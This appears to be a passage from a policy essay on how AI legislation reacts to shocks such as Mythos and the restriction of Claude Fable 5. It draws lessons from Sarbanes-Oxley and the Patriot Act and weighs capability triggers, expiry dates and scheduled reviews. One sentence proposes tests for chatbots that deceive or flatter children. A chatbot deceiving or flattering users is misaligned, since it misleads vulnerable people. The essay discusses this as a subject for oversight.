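Others thought the government was drawing the wrong lesson even about hacking. The University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* argues that weak defences are a bigger problem than the model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes "an edge of panic" in the debate and warns against ever-tighter limits on access to AI.

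The debate did widen after the summer's incidents, and by December a House draft covered the pace of development.

#### Only the first shock may count

Leicht suspected that politicians would take sides after the first shock and that later shocks would change little. So far the evidence is mostly against this. American politicians reacted differently to each of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mythos, and bills in Congress became stronger after the summer's incidents. OpenAI endorsed state bills it had previously declined to support.

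But early choices can persist. In June the White House chose a voluntary review, and in September it responded to a different problem with a voluntary accord. Opponents also learn from each fight. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, predicted that the opponents of California's SB 1047 would be more effective next time because they already knew one another and had learned which arguments to use.

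### The cost of warning too early

Leicht's 2024 article also warned advocates about the risk of appearing to raise false alarms. After ChatGPT's release, some of them cited the threat of AI-assisted biological weapons to make AI's dangers vivid to politicians. Their careful qualifications often got lost in short meetings and news reports. When later evidence suggested that current models added little to the biological weapons threat, the advocates lost credibility.

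A warning can be right even if the harm hasn't happened yet, as California's expert report on AI suggested in June 2025. Suppose the true risk of an AI-assisted attack were 10% a year. There would still be a 73% chance of no attack in three years. A legislator who began by thinking the risk was equally likely to be 10% or zero should, after three years without an attack, still see a 42% chance that it is 10%, down from 50%. Many people would instead dismiss the warning altogether. Advocates can partly protect themselves against this by stating in advance a probability, a period, and what evidence would change their minds.

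Leicht thought advocates should have used the attention after ChatGPT mainly to build and protect government institutes that test AI, since these attracted less opposition than binding rules and could gain expertise before the next shock. This advice has held up well. The American institute outlived Biden's order and was already testing models when Mythos appeared. But it had no power to stop a release, and building an institute does not settle what it may do.

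### What haste does to a law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a well-known example of a law made in a crisis, followed accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July 2002, 240 days after Enron filed for bankruptcy. The House had passed a bill in April, but the Senate acted only in July, when the WorldCom scandal had renewed the pressure. As in the model of fading attention, a second shock got a slow bill passed.

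*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) criticises four parts of the Act. They required independent audit committees, restricted the consulting services auditors could sell to their audit clients, banned company loans to executives, and made executives certify their companies' accounts. Reformers had promoted some of these ideas long before Enron collapsed, and Romano argues that the ideas had little or nothing to do with why it collapsed. Existing research suggested that the rules would not work, but legislators missed or ignored it. The Senate adopted the loan ban in place of a disclosure rule without floor debate.

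Romano's explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes that a shock will weaken the opponents of regulation. The scandals helped the bill pass by discrediting business groups and accountants, who were also the people most likely to point out its faults. Hart (2009), in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, agrees that the Act came from the public's need for action in a crisis and not from sound principles.

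Coates (2007), in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, rejects the charge that the Act was a costly overreaction and expects it to bring net benefits in the long run. The Act's main purpose was to fix auditing, which nearly everyone agreed had been working badly, and Coates considers the new board that oversees auditors its most promising part. Romano's criticism does not cover that board. Coates and Romano could therefore both be right, since Congress may have created a useful institution while also passing some badly chosen rules. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, similarly admits the Act's "uneven craftsmanship" but finds signs that it had improved how companies were run.

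Coates and Suraj Srinivasan's *SOX after Ten Years* found the Act largely intact, though regulators had significantly changed how they applied section 404, which deals with companies' financial controls. The review also concluded that fully quantifying the costs and benefits of financial rules was still not feasible, so the evidence that the Act survived is stronger than the evidence that it was worth its cost.

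In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied why some reforms last. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks, but the groups and committees that wanted such breaks remained, and Congress gradually added new breaks. Airline deregulation was more durable. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines built businesses that depended on the new system. In Patashnik's account, a reform is more likely to last if it dismantles the institutions that supported the old policy and gives powerful groups a reason to defend the new one.

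A law requiring yearly AI audits might last longer than a simple duty to report to the government, because auditing firms would earn money from it and lobby to keep it. Biden's reporting requirement had no such defenders. But auditors would have the same reason to defend a useless audit, so a law's survival is weak evidence that the law is good.

Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that public attention gives politicians more will to act but makes policy less precise. Attention is most useful for stopping measures, and it helped defeat the ban on state AI laws. Leicht would prefer specialists to reach a compromise before the public gets involved when rules need careful design, such as those on frontier models. Leicht acknowledges that this means the public has its say later. The approach also relies on AI companies compromising while few people are watching. Leicht thinks the threat of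 harsher rules later should persuade them, but OpenAI called for binding national rules only in September 2026, when the subject was already prominent.

Hasty executive action can also discourage companies from disclosing dangers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on what they learn about and miss what companies hide. After the sudden restriction of Claude Fable 5, a developer that discovered a dangerous biological capability might hesitate to tell the government, which would weaken any strategy that relies on such warnings. A clear duty to report, with known consequences, would reduce this problem.

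### How to prepare a law before the shock

#### Drafted bills

Besides saving time, drafting a bill early lets sponsors test it with lawyers and likely opponents before anyone is in a hurry. Leicht also advises specialists to prepare better versions of the ideas that politicians will probably propose anyway. If legislators want to protect children from chatbots, for instance, specialists could offer tests for deception and flattery instead of age checks. Such tests might also be useful for more advanced models.

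Romano describes the danger that advocates will attach an old proposal to a new crisis it would not have prevented. A sponsor can guard against this by stating which problems the bill is meant to solve and checking after a shock whether it would have made any difference. The bill's text can also go out of date before a shock occurs.

#### Powers that start at a set capability level

Congress could pass a law now whose strictest duties take effect only when a model reaches a specified result on an official test. This might attract sceptics, since the duties would cost companies little if the capability never arrived. It would also let Congress decide how to respond before any panic.

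Legislators can pass a law that takes effect only after a trigger event, and this can work if the event is easy to recognise. Thirteen American states had abortion bans designed to take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, as it did in 2022. A dangerous AI capability is much harder to recognise than a court ruling, because testers may not find everything a model can do and a company may improve the model after the test. A measure such as the computing power used in training is easier to check, but it becomes a less accurate guide to capability as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

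The trigger also has to allow for preparation time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, a regulator that needs 18 months to prepare for models that can do 80-hour tasks would have to start when models can do 10-hour tasks. But an early trigger will also produce more false alarms, and companies will object to paying for them.

Legislators can change a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. In 1985 Congress set limits on the federal deficit, with automatic spending cuts if it missed them. It loosened the limits two years later and replaced the system in 1990.

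#### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes an uncertain law easier to accept and forces legislators to revisit it. The June 2026 House draft's override of state AI laws, for example, would expire after three years.

Powers that legislators grant in a crisis can outlast their expiry dates. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress set sixteen of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made fourteen of them permanent. Useful rules can also disappear because a minority blocks their renewal. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed after ten years when its supporters could not get Congress to renew it. An AI law that expired during a period with few incidents might be especially hard to renew, even if the law was one reason there were so few.

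#### Scheduled reviews

A review lets officials update a law without putting all of it at risk. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must check every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing.

Legislators can ignore a review, and companies can use it to argue for weaker rules. Yearly reviews may also be too slow for AI, so the responsible agency could start one early after a major advance. If the agency can change technical definitions itself, it can respond faster than a legislature, but a new administration could use the same power to exempt nearly every model. Congress could instead make the old definitions expire unless it votes on the agency's recommendations, though a deadlock would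 leave the law without definitions.
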